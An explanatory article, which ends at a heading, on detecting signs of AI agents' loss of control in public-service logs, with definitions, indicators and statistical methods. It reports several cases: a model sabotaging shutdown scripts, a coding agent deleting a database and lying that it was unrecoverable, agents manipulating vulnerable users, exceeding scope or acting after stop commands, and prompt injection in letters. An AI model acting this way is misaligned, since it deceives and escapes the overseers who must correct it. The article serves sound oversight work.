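# Anomaly detection for AI agents in public services: finding signs of loss of control in system logs

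## AI agents in public services and the logs they leave

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for cases that depart from an established pattern. Banks use it on card payments and network engineers use it on traffic between computers, but its use on AI agents is newer. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task through a series of actions with software tools, such as opening a file, searching a database, and drafting and sending a letter. While the agent runs, the software around it writes time-stamped records of events, called logs, and a separate program can search them for behaviour unlike the agent's past behaviour. Specialists use the term "loss of control" for cases where an agent acts outside its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results. Public bodies have a particular reason to look for signs of this, because their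 agents may handle tax files, benefit claims and medical evidence, and the harm may fall on people who never chose to deal with an AI system.

### What makes a system an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, the model runs in a loop with software that gives it a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to open a claimant's record. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes its next request. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it. Each pass through the loop is a step. Programmers don't fix the order of the steps in advance, and two runs at the same task can take different routes. This makes agents useful for untidy work such as correspondence, but it also means that nobody can list every normal sequence beforehand, as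 one more or less could for a payroll program.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says that, roughly, ordinary generative AI describes what to do, while agentic AI attempts to do it. The guide illustrates four levels of autonomy with the example of arranging a meeting. At level one, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At level two, it drafts an invitation for approval. At level three, it schedules the meeting on delegated authority, logs its actions and notifies the user. At level four, it also monitors people's calendars for changes and reschedules within set limits, passing exceptions to a human. A detector has almost nothing to monitor at level one, because a person takes the only consequential action. From level three upwards, the log may be the first place anyone could notice a mistake.

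A chatbot can do less than these systems. GOV.UK Chat, a question-answering service in the British government's app, had a soft launch on 26 March 2026, and Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in the weeks that followed. Its answers depend on what departments have published on GOV.UK. A wrong answer can mislead somebody badly, but answering a question does not change a claim or move money. The boundary between chatbots and agents is shifting, though. An official blog post, *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), describes experimental work on passing users from the chatbot to a department's own AI agent. A separate GOV.UK assistant, aimed first at employment support, is an agentic system that goes beyond answering questions, according to Anthropic, the American company that supplies its model.

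Fixed scoring algorithms are older than either and much simpler. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps pick Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*; staff then decide what happens to the claim. Such a model takes in the facts of a case and returns a score or a ranking. It has no tools, so there is no chain of actions to trace afterwards.

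### Agents at work in government

Japan is introducing agents across all its national government ministries. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI*, the official page of a platform for about 180,000 national government employees, gives 20 October 2026 as the introduction date of two agent environments, "Agent Chat" and "GENAI Workbench". Users previously had to enter a separate prompt for each task. Now they can upload the audio of a meeting and the agent prepares and translates the minutes, as Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform* reports. The Workbench, due around December, can carry out chains of file operations, commands and web retrievals that run to tens or hundreds of steps, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表*. It is open only to staff who pass a literacy check and whom an administrator has confirmed.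 Both environments are still on trial, and the government will consider full use from fiscal 2027. Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026) cautions that the 180,000 figure counts people with access, not actual users.

Diia, Ukraine's state portal and app for public services, has an AI agent that citizens use directly. The agent, Diia.AI, issues income certificates on the portal. Since May 2026 it has also issued residency certificates for adults and children in the mobile app, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). A residency certificate is an official document, and a citizen can now get one by typing a sentence. Diia.AI also notifies people of traffic fines and gives them a link to pay. The service is in open beta and can take only a few actions. The ministry calls it the world's first national AI agent. The OECD's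 *Diia.AI* (2026) makes the same claim, but a national contact point supplied that entry, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

In late 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced agentic AI for all its employees, for multi-step work that includes meeting management, pre-market reviews, inspections and compliance. Use is voluntary. The agency says that more than 70% of staff had adopted Elsa, an earlier tool based on a language model. That figure gives some indication of staff interest but does not measure how many people now use agents.

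### One trajectory, line by line

None of these bodies publishes its agents' logs as a matter of course, so an invented case has to serve. Imagine a benefits agency whose agent handles incoming correspondence. It reads a letter, finds the claimant, looks up the rules, drafts a reply and passes the case to an officer. It may read claimants' records and may not change them. The agent gets through 20,000 letters a day, each in a session of its own, and a session takes about 50 steps, well within the range that Japan's Workbench allows. Six lines from one session might look like this:

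| Time | Agent identity | Tool | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | corr-agent-07 | read_letter | letter 5531 | success |
| 09:14:05 | corr-agent-07 | open_record | claimant 20418 | success |
| 09:14:09 | corr-agent-07 | search_guidance | "change of address" | 3 documents |
| 09:14:16 | corr-agent-07 | update_address | claimant 20418 | refused: read-only |
| 09:14:21 | corr-agent-07 | draft_reply | letter 5531 | draft saved |
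| 09:14:24 | corr-agent-07 | send_to_officer | letter 5531 | queued |

A claimant wrote to say she had moved. The agent opened her letter and her record, found the guidance, tried to change the address on its own, was refused, then drafted a reply and handed the case on. These lines are part of a trajectory, which is the ordered record of one agent's work on one task. It includes the agent's inputs, its tool calls, their results and, if someone keeps it, the model's written reasoning. The full trajectory would also include the text of the letter, the guidance the search returned and the draft reply.

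The fourth line deserves attention. The permission system refused the request, so the address stayed as it was, but the line doesn't show why the model made the request. Perhaps the guidance told the reader to "update the address" and the model took this literally, or perhaps the letter contained a hidden instruction meant for an AI system (prompt injection). One refused call among fifty is probably not a concern, but four hundred in a morning would be worth following up.

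The second column matters because the log would mix the agent's actions with an officer's if the agent worked under her account, and no later analysis could reliably separate them. The Canadian guide therefore recommends a distinct identity for each agent.

### Four kinds of record, and who holds them

The extract above is a tool-call record, written by the software that carries out the model's requests. How much it contains is partly a privacy decision. The Government of Canada advises agencies to log the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of parameters, and to keep the raw values only where oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. This protects claimants, but it also limits what an analyst can learn. With types alone, an analyst could see that a session had passed a claimant number to the database forty times, but not whether the calls concerned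 one claimant or forty.

An application log records events in the running of the service itself, such as a session starting, a connection timing out or a new version of the model going live. Without this log, an analyst who finds that every session has looked different since Tuesday may not know that the agency changed the model on Monday night.

Each system an agent uses, such as the benefits database, the identity service, another department's register or an outside website, keeps its own access log of which account requested what and whether it received it. The agent's software does not write these logs, so a gap or fault in the tool-call record does not carry over into them. In one of the Canadian guide's illustrative cases, a triage agent drafts replies and routes cases, but certain reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as closed. During a surge,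 clients' tickets begin to close before anyone has properly served them. Those calls could look like ordinary replies and routings in a tool-call record, but the closures would show up in the ticketing system's own log.

The last kind is written reasoning, the text in which the model works out what to do next. It is the only one of the four that directly concerns why the agent acted, and the Australian Government wants agentic systems to generate "auditable reasoning logs" for this purpose. It is also the least reliable evidence of the four, because the text may not match the computation that led to the action.

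Who holds these records depends on how the agency buys its agent. If the model runs on an outside company's servers while the agency runs the loop and the tools, the agency has the application log and the tool-call record. The supplier has its own copy of the model's input and output for as long as the contract lets it keep one. If the agency instead buys the whole agent as a hosted product, the tool-call record also starts out with the supplier, and the agency sees whatever the product exports. Access logs belong to the owner of the system that the agent reached, so the agency has the logs for its own database but must ask another department for the logs of that department's register. The model's written reasoning is usually produced on the supplier's machines, and the supplier may pass it on in full, as a summary or not at all.

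Public statements about these arrangements tend to focus on confidentiality. Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini model through the Vertex AI cloud platform, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025) promises that sensitive information stays within Diia's own secure perimeter. The FDA promises that its models do not train on the data that staff enter. Neither commitment specifies who could produce the complete trajectory of a session if something went wrong in it. Japan's standards come closer to an answer because they divide the work inside government. 春夏冬 reports that each ministry's administrators track usage and cost, while the platform's developers at the Digital Agency must maintain an audit trail that nobody can alter. An inquiry into a single odd session would presumably need records from both groups.

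We assume the invented benefits agency uses the first arrangement. It runs the agent loop itself, using an outside company's model, keeps its own application, access and tool-call logs, and receives a summary of the model's reasoning.

### What an anomaly detector does with the logs

With 20,000 sessions a day and 50 steps per session, the agency's tool-call record grows by a million lines a day. At five minutes per session, checking one day's sessions would take almost 1,700 hours, which is full-time work for more than 220 people. The agency therefore needs a way to select which sessions people review.

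An anomaly detector makes that choice by comparing new activity with a baseline, a description of normal behaviour learned from earlier logs. It gives each new event or trajectory an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from the baseline, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For example, suppose past sessions opened an average of 1.2 claimant records, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.5. A simple score is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. A session that opens three records scores (3 − 1.2) / 0.5 = 3.6, and one that opens four scores 5.6. With a threshold of 5, only the session with four records raises an alarm. The agent in that session may have opened files unrelated to its task, or it may have been handling a letter about a family of four.

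The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes the technique similarly and acknowledges its weaknesses. A detector needs a substantial history before its baseline is reliable. A threshold that is too sensitive produces many false alarms, while one that is too cautious misses real trouble. There can also be a delay between the start of an anomaly and the point at which the score crosses the threshold.

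Anomaly detection on an agent's logs examines the behaviour of the AI system, whereas the fraud detection that people usually associate with benefits agencies examines the behaviour of claimants. Both can use the same statistics, but their mistakes have different consequences. The Department for Work and Pensions' trial looks for claims that may be wrong, and the claimant suffers the consequences of a mistaken flag. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that IBTimes UK cites, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error, and that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and claimants from outside the UK. A false alarm about an agent takes up some of an officer's time and perhaps delays a letter.

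Fraud detection and anomaly detection on an agent's logs can involve the same claimant's file. Suppose a fraud model flagged claimant 20418 last week, and this morning the correspondence agent opened her record during a session about somebody else's letter. The fraud flag concerns whether her claim is correct. The detector on the agent's logs scores the session, and her honesty doesn't affect that score.

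## What loss of control means and which signs of it reach a log

An alarm in the invented benefits agency means only that a session was unlike earlier ones. The agency needs a definition of loss of control to decide whether the alarm is also a sign of it. Published definitions differ so widely that a single refused tool call might meet one, while another requires more than a billion dollars of damage.

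### One forbidden act, or an agent that nobody can stop

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sets two conditions for loss of control. The AI system must depart from its authorised constraints, and the departure must leave the human operator unable to "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted results. Suppose the agency's correspondence agent finds a way to change a claimant's address, which it has no permission to do. This meets the first condition. But if an officer can restore the old address and suspend the agent's account, the second is not met, and the agency has a breach to investigate rather than a loss of control.

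The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more narrowly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside "anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a case with a very expensive recovery would count. The new wording includes such cases. The word "anyone" matters to a public body that rents its agent. If the agency's staff cannot stop the agent but the supplier can cut off the model, the case arguably meets the Institute's condition about the operator but not the Safety Report's definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition because it is narrow and keeps plans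 for catastrophes separate from plans for lesser failures.

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025, S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, takes the opposite approach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its definition, which covers an AI system that does any of seven things: acts against its instructions, breaks rules that people have set, alters safety constraints without authorisation, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity. Nothing in the list depends on whether anyone can stop the system. The words about harm seem to apply only to the last item, although "otherwise" leaves some room to argue that they apply to the whole list.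 If they apply only to the last item, the agent's refused request to change an address could already be a loss-of-control scenario. A later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), lists loss of control of a model separately from a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, also counts a trajectory as loss of control after one unauthorised act, provided that the act changes something in the outside world and no safeguard interrupts the change. Forbidden actions that the agent only considers, or that the system blocks, do not count. This definition suits experiments because a program can check the state of a simulated database, with no need to guess at motives. In a working agency, however, the same class would include both a wrong address that an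 officer corrects within a minute and an agent that nobody can shut down.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. They use cost as a proxy for severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They call an event below about $1.4 billion a Deviation. This threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 American risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this category. The other four end in human extinction, which they call Strict loss of control.

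They don't regard Deviation as loss of control. Their examples of it include a coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. They concede that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, read literally, could cover both cases, because it refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

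The scale has a weakness when applied to a single agency, because it uses the same cost estimate to represent both severity and persistence. If an agent defeated every attempt to stop it for a week but did only $5 million of damage, the agency's staff would reasonably say they had lost control that week, yet the scale has no obvious place for such an agent.

The Institute's definition is probably the most useful for work with logs, because each of its conditions has its own evidence. Permission decisions in the tool-call record show whether the agent stayed within its limits. It is harder to establish whether anyone could stop the agent or undo the results, and often the only evidence is a record of an attempt to do so.

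### Four explanations for the same log lines

Suppose corr-agent-07 opens forty claimants' records during a session about one letter. The cause may be a malfunction, such as a faulty update that makes the search tool return the wrong claimant numbers. It may be misuse, such as an officer asking the agent to look up her neighbours. An attacker may have hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in the letter. Or the agent may have gone beyond its task without any such prompting, and carried on after an officer tried to suspend it. In all four cases, the tool-call record could contain the same forty lines, each ending in "success".

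These explanations can overlap, because malfunction, misuse and hijacking are causes, while loss of control is a state that any of them might bring about. Stix and colleagues expect the trigger to be either misalignment, where a system's goals or behaviour conflict with what people intended, or what they call pure malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a person could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control. So an investigator who has found the hidden instruction in the letter still has to check whether staff could have stopped the agent.

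More complete logs make it easier to distinguish malfunction, misuse, hijacking and loss of control. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that a trajectory log link the task and the system's configuration to the information the agent retrieved, the permissions it checked, the human interventions and the effects outside the system. At the benefits agency, a change of software version just before the forty lookups would suggest a malfunction. The original request and the name of the person who made it could reveal misuse, and the full text of the letter could reveal a hijacking. For loss of control, the useful entries are those that record an officer's attempt to intervene and what the agent did afterwards. An agency that keeps letter text out of its logs for privacy may miss a hijacking unless it stores the text elsewhere with stricter access.

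### Seven indicators and the traces they leave

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence services developed to warn of military attack. They define an indicator as a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication as documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They propose seven indicators but give no specific detection signs for manipulation and few for self-preserving behaviour, so the traces in those two rows are inferences from the definitions.

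| Indicator | Meaning | Possible trace at the benefits agency | How much reaches a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of a different goal behind an appearance of compliance | Missing reasoning, or stated reasons that do not fit the tool calls beside them | Little, especially where the agency receives only a summary of the reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting susceptible people, or influencing staff or other agents to gain access | Repeated appeals to the one officer who approves most requests | Little, because each message can look ordinary |
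| Deception | Creating false beliefs through misstatement or omission | A reply that says "address updated" when the database holds no such change | Some, if an analyst compares the two records |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | An edit to a shutdown script, or tool calls after a stop command | A lot for interference with controls, little for hidden errors |
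| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking tools, data or permissions beyond the authorised limits | Unusual permission requests, connections to unknown addresses, bulk exports | A lot |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competent pursuit of a wrong goal that gave good results in training | Quickly closed cases whose claimants soon write again | Little in one session, more in outcomes over several weeks |
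| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual decline in alignment during use | A slow rise in refused calls, or a model change that nobody recorded | Little in one session, more over several months |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest to observe, since an agent almost always has to call a system that keeps a log to obtain a permission or send out a file. Interference with shutdown can be just as visible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. A model that disables a shutdown script has to change a file or run a command, and ordinary software can record both.

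Manipulation is much harder to detect. The Institute cites research in which models learned to target users who were vulnerable to manipulation and behaved properly with everyone else, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. In an agency that handles 20,000 letters a day, 2 per cent would be 400 letters. The tool calls for those letters might be the same as for the other 19,600, with only the wording of the replies differing.

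Goal misgeneralization is also hard to detect because the agent works competently. In one experiment the Institute describes, researchers trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. A correspondence agent could similarly have learned to close cases even though the agency wanted it to resolve them, and its logs would contain a steady series of successful closures.

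Even a strong trace does not establish a motive. According to the Institute, the coding agent that deleted the production database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The Institute interprets this episode as involving deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. A log could establish the deletion and the fake records, and a successful restoration would prove the claim false. It is harder to know whether the agent was hiding an error or clumsily trying to repair it, because both could produce the same database entries.

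A trace of this kind is therefore best treated as a loss-of-control signal, an event or pattern that is evidence of present or approaching loss of control but does not prove it. Combinations of signals should in principle carry more weight than single signals, but nobody has established which combinations do. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), existing studies have not settled which behaviours, taken together, would distinguish a system approaching loss of control from one that failed in a particular test. The Institute gives no weights either, so an agency that combines indicators into a risk score has to invent its own weights.

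### Warning levels for the world as a whole

The Institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, modelled partly on the British government's terrorism threat levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator in research, testing or production, meaning real use. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in production, or several research findings converge on one indicator. Level 3 involves consistent patterns across different deployments, or two or more indicators in one system. Level 4 adds widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work, and people suffer harm on a large scale.

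These levels describe the state of the world. If corr-agent-07 edited its own monitoring settings this morning, the agency would have one production incident to report, but the level might not change. A level that indicates little danger would not make the edit acceptable.

The wording is also too loose for grading individual cases. One criterion for level 4 is that three or more indicators converge in a single case, and the Institute finds three in the case of the deleted database. If that criterion were sufficient, one company's accident would have put the whole world at level 4 in 2025. The criteria presumably apply together, but the scale does not make this clear. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

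Recent incidents also blur the boundary between research and production that the lower levels depend on. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes agents that intruded into another organisation's production systems during their developer's internal tests, causing a real security breach there. Bouke found 22 publicly documented incidents between January 2025 and September 2026 in which agents exceeded, or tried to exceed, the scope their operators had approved.

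### Three invented cases

The benefits agency's agent receives a letter about a medical reassessment and requests the claimant's medical file. The permission system denies the request. The agent then searches a shared folder for a copy, much as an agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal in 2026 kept trying after refusals. Bouke distinguishes the possible outcomes. If the agent reports that it cannot finish and hands the letter to an officer, it has made a safe stop. If the folder is also closed to it, the log should record a blocked out-of-scope attempt, and the session may continue. If the agent opens the copy, Bouke calls this a scope escape.

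Ying and colleagues would see loss of control only if the agent obtained the copy and caused an external effect with it. The U.S. Congress bill could also cover the blocked attempt. Stix and colleagues would classify even a successful attempt as a Deviation. The Institute's definition is harder to apply. The model runs on a supplier's servers, so the text of the medical file leaves the agency as soon as the agent reads it, and nobody can undo that disclosure. Still, the definition most naturally means that prevention, constraint and reversal must all have failed, and officers who can close the folder and end the session have kept some control.

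The log should include refused attempts because they help to separate the agent's behaviour from the strength of the barrier. Bouke writes the probability of escape at each attempt as e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the probability that such a try succeeds. If a is 40 per cent and b is 5 per cent, e is 2 per cent. An agent that strays in only 2 per cent of attempts but always succeeds has the same e, so a log of successful actions alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

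The chance of escape also depends on the number of retries. If the probabilities stay constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is (e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K), where e is the probability of escape at each attempt and h is the probability that the session ends at each attempt, whether by escape or by a safe stop. Suppose the agent cannot complete the task within its permissions, and at each attempt it has a 2 per cent chance of escaping and an 8 per cent chance of stopping safely. Then h is 10 per cent, and the chance of escape within ten attempts is about 13 per cent. If only the chance of a safe stop changes, rising to 38 per cent, the chance of escape falls to about 5 per cent. Safe stops are therefore worth recording as a separate outcome, but only 20 of the 102 agent-safety evaluations in Bouke's audit recorded them alongside out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification.

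In another invented case, the agent's permissions grow over a year. In January it can only read records. In March a manager lets it correct addresses, and in June it gets permission to issue small payments. By December it sends replies without an officer's approval, and most of the staff who used to answer letters have moved to other work. Somebody approved every change and the agent never exceeds its permissions, so the definitions that require an unauthorised act do not apply.

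Yet the agency may find it very hard to do without the agent. If an officer needs ten minutes to answer a letter, answering 20,000 letters a day would take more than 3,300 hours of work, or over 440 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the erosion of control through over-reliance "passive" loss of control and distinguishes it from the active scenarios that its definition addresses. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) takes a broader view, in which loss of control can build up through drift and dependency without a single decisive event. Stix and colleagues also warn that it can be a "creeping problem", with no clear moment when people lost control.

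A detector that scores one session at a time would probably miss a gradual increase in an agent's access and autonomy, particularly if the agency keeps updating the baseline to match the agent's new duties. The evidence is in the history of permission grants and the falling number of human approvals. Grants that managers requested reflect a policy, but repeated requests by the agent for more access than its task required are a possible sign of unauthorised resource acquisition.

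In the last case, the agency has authorised an agent to send routine letters, and an officer enters the wrong appeal deadline in its guidance. The agent follows the guidance and sends 10,000 wrong letters in half a day, and some claimants may lose their right to appeal. To reach the $1.4 billion threshold, the letters would have to cause an average of $140,000 of damage each. More fundamentally, the agent did what its instructions and permissions allowed, so definitions that require unauthorised behaviour would not count this as loss of control. Automation multiplied a human error, and the individual log lines would look normal despite the harm.

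That assessment would change if an officer noticed the mistake and issued a stop command at 11:02, but the agent sent another 300 letters before somebody disconnected it at 11:20. The stop command withdrew permission, so every later letter would be unauthorised. Ying and colleagues would class this as "post-stop publication" and count it as loss of control. Under the Institute's definition, the agency would arguably have lost control for eighteen minutes and regained it when somebody disconnected the agent. The log would show this only if it contained the stop command as well as the letters, because the 300 late send events would otherwise look the same as the 10,000 before them.

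## How a model learns normal behaviour from logs

A single rule that raises an alarm for any action after a stop command would catch the 300 late letters in the last example. Rules like this work when people can list the forbidden behaviour in advance. An anomaly detector looks for unusual behaviour that nobody listed, so it needs a baseline of normal behaviour. Software first sorts log lines into event types, groups the events by session, and turns each session into numbers or an ordered list. It then fits the baseline to past sessions and scores new ones against it. A mistake in the sorting or grouping can hide an incident from every later step.

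### From log lines to sessions

The benefits agency's tool-call record needs little sorting because it already has columns. An event type can be the tool's name plus the result, such as "update_address, refused". Application logs are messier because they contain short sentences that programmers wrote, with names and numbers that the software fills in as it runs. Log parsing separates the fixed words of each sentence, called its template, from the parts that vary. For example, "Update refused for claimant 20418" becomes "Update refused for claimant *".

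He, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Drain*, describe a widely used parser that does this line by line as the log arrives. Drain sorts each line by its number of words and then by its first word, which leaves a short list of candidate templates. It compares the line with each candidate, position by position:

similarity = positions with the same word / number of words in the line

If the line's similarity to the closest template reaches a set threshold, the line joins that template, and any word that differs becomes a wildcard. Otherwise the line starts a new template.

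With a threshold of 0.5, Drain groups the lines "Update refused for claimant 20418" and "Update refused for claimant 31702", because four of their five words match, which gives a similarity of 0.8. The template becomes "Update refused for claimant *". If the next line is "Update accepted for claimant 20418", only three words match the template, because a wildcard does not count as a match, but the similarity of 0.6 is still above the threshold. Drain then changes the template to "Update * for claimant *", and the event type no longer distinguishes a refusal from a success. This would seriously hamper a search for signs of loss of control. The agency can avoid it by sorting on the first two words, raising the threshold, or recording the result in a separate column.

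Parsing accuracy varies a lot from log to log. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, gives Drain an average grouping accuracy of 0.79 across 17 kinds of log. Drain scored 1.00 on logs from the Hadoop file system, which spreads files over many computers, but 0.22 on logs from OpenStack, a program for running cloud servers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that earlier parsers did badly on message types with few examples, and these rare messages are often the interesting ones.

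Language models can improve parsing, but they may give identical lines different templates on different occasions, which would make a routine event look new. *DeepParse* (2026) avoids this by having a language model write the patterns for the variable parts and using Drain to parse the logs.

The events then need grouping. An agent's log normally has a session identifier, so the session is the natural group. Without one, analysts divide the log by the hour or by a fixed number of lines, and the choice of grouping changes the data considerably. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) grouped the log of a supercomputer, Blue Gene/L, in several ways. In the training data, 18.6 per cent of hour-long groups contained an anomaly, compared with 10.6 per cent of blocks of 100 lines and 45.2 per cent of sessions. But if an agent opens one unnecessary record in each of forty sessions,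 no single session looks odd, so an agency that groups by session should also keep daily totals for each agent.

Finally, the session must be converted into a form that a model can use. A count vector lists how often each event type occurred, which is compact but discards the order that a sequence would keep. For free text, software can compute an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. MySQL's *Anomaly Detection for Logs*, the manual for a feature of a commercial database product, describes extracting the templates with a newer version of Drain and then combining embeddings with keyword weights.

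### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

*Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a standard survey, distinguishes three types of anomaly. A point anomaly is unusual by itself, such as a session that opens 400 records. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its circumstances. For example, 2,000 sessions in an hour may be normal on a Monday morning but very strange at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A collective anomaly is a group of events that is unusual even though each event is ordinary, such as 40 permitted lookups during work on one letter.

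The type of anomaly depends partly on the unit of analysis. Those forty lookups are a collective anomaly when a detector scores single events. If the agency counts lookups per session instead, the session becomes a point anomaly, which is much easier to find.

### Distance from the average

The simplest score, which was 5.6 for the session with four open records, is z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the new value, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. It finds point anomalies and is easy to explain to an officer, but it handles each measurement separately.

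The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how measurements vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the session's list of measurements, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of measurements rises and falls together. For two measurements with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation r, the formula becomes D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

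Suppose sessions that open more records also tend to draft more replies, with a correlation of 0.8. One session is two standard deviations above average on both, perhaps because a family wrote in about several claims, and its D² is 4.4. Another is two standard deviations above average on records but two below on replies, and its D² is 40. Neither session would stand out on a single z-score, but the second session's combination is very unusual. If the measurements follow bell curves, only 1 per cent of normal sessions would have a D² above 9.2. Real counts often don't follow bell curves (most sessions have no refused calls at all), so the agency should check that percentage on its own data.

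*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) applies this method to agent logs. Shukla's program converts each measurement to a z-score against a moving window of recent values, combines the z-scores into five scores for areas such as safety and cost, and computes D² for the five together. A sudden gain in efficiency and a simultaneous fall in safety could then raise an alarm even if each change alone was modest.

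Methods based on averages miss anomalies in the order of actions. A session in which the agent sends a reply before opening the record has the same counts as one in which it opens the record first. These methods also miss contextual anomalies unless the agency accounts for the circumstances, for instance by keeping separate averages for nights and weekends.

### Isolation forest

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) measures how easily random cuts separate one session from the others. The algorithm draws a random sample of sessions, picks a measurement such as the number of records opened, and cuts at a random point between its lowest and highest values. It then cuts each side again in the same way, until every session stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A session with 400 records opened will usually be alone after a few cuts, while an ordinary session needs many.

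The algorithm repeats this for many trees and averages the results. In Weka's *IsolationForest*, an implementation in a free machine-learning package, the default is 100 trees with 256 cases each. The score is

s = 2^(−h / c(n))

where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the session and c(n) is the average to expect in a sample of n, about 10.2 for 256 cases. A session that needs 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44.

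The method relies on anomalies being "few and different" (Liu, Ting and Zhou, *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, 2012). If an attacker hijacked forty sessions in the same way, they would resemble one another, and a cut would be less likely to isolate any of them. Building each tree from a small random sample reduces this problem. A sample of 256 from the day's 20,000 sessions would contain about 0.5 hijacked sessions on average, so most trees would have at most one.

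Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that isolation forests are effective at finding geometrically isolated points, meaning cases that lie far from the others. Point anomalies and unusual combinations of measurements fit this description. With count vectors as input, however, neither an isolation forest nor the Mahalanobis distance can take the order of events into account.

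### Predicting the next event

Order is the basis of Du, Li and colleagues' *DeepLog* (2017), which borrows an idea from language modelling. Event types take the place of words, a session takes the place of a sentence, and the model learns which event usually comes next. DeepLog is still a common point of comparison, for example in *Exploring Block Anomaly Detection In HDFS Log Data Analysis* (2026). The simplest version of the idea only requires counting:

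P(next event is k, given the last N events) = times k followed those N events / times those N events occurred

DeepLog instead uses an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier events and can therefore use a longer history. In the main test, on a log from the Hadoop file system, the network received the last ten events and estimated the probability that each of 29 event types would come next. DeepLog accepted the actual event as normal if its type was among the nine most probable. A separate model checks the values in each log line, including the time since the previous event.

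Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1 per cent of the log. It missed 619 of 15,200 anomalous sessions and raised 833 false alarms among more than 550,000 normal ones. A plain table of counts that used only the previous event came surprisingly close, missing 739 and raising 1,360 false alarms. The table's accuracy fell sharply with longer histories, while DeepLog's stayed fairly stable.

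The Hadoop log may just be an easy test. *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) tested models trained on labelled normal and anomalous sessions. On this log, a random forest, which takes a vote among simple decision trees, scored 99.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of missed incidents and false alarms, and an LSTM scored 98.5.

### A score worked by hand

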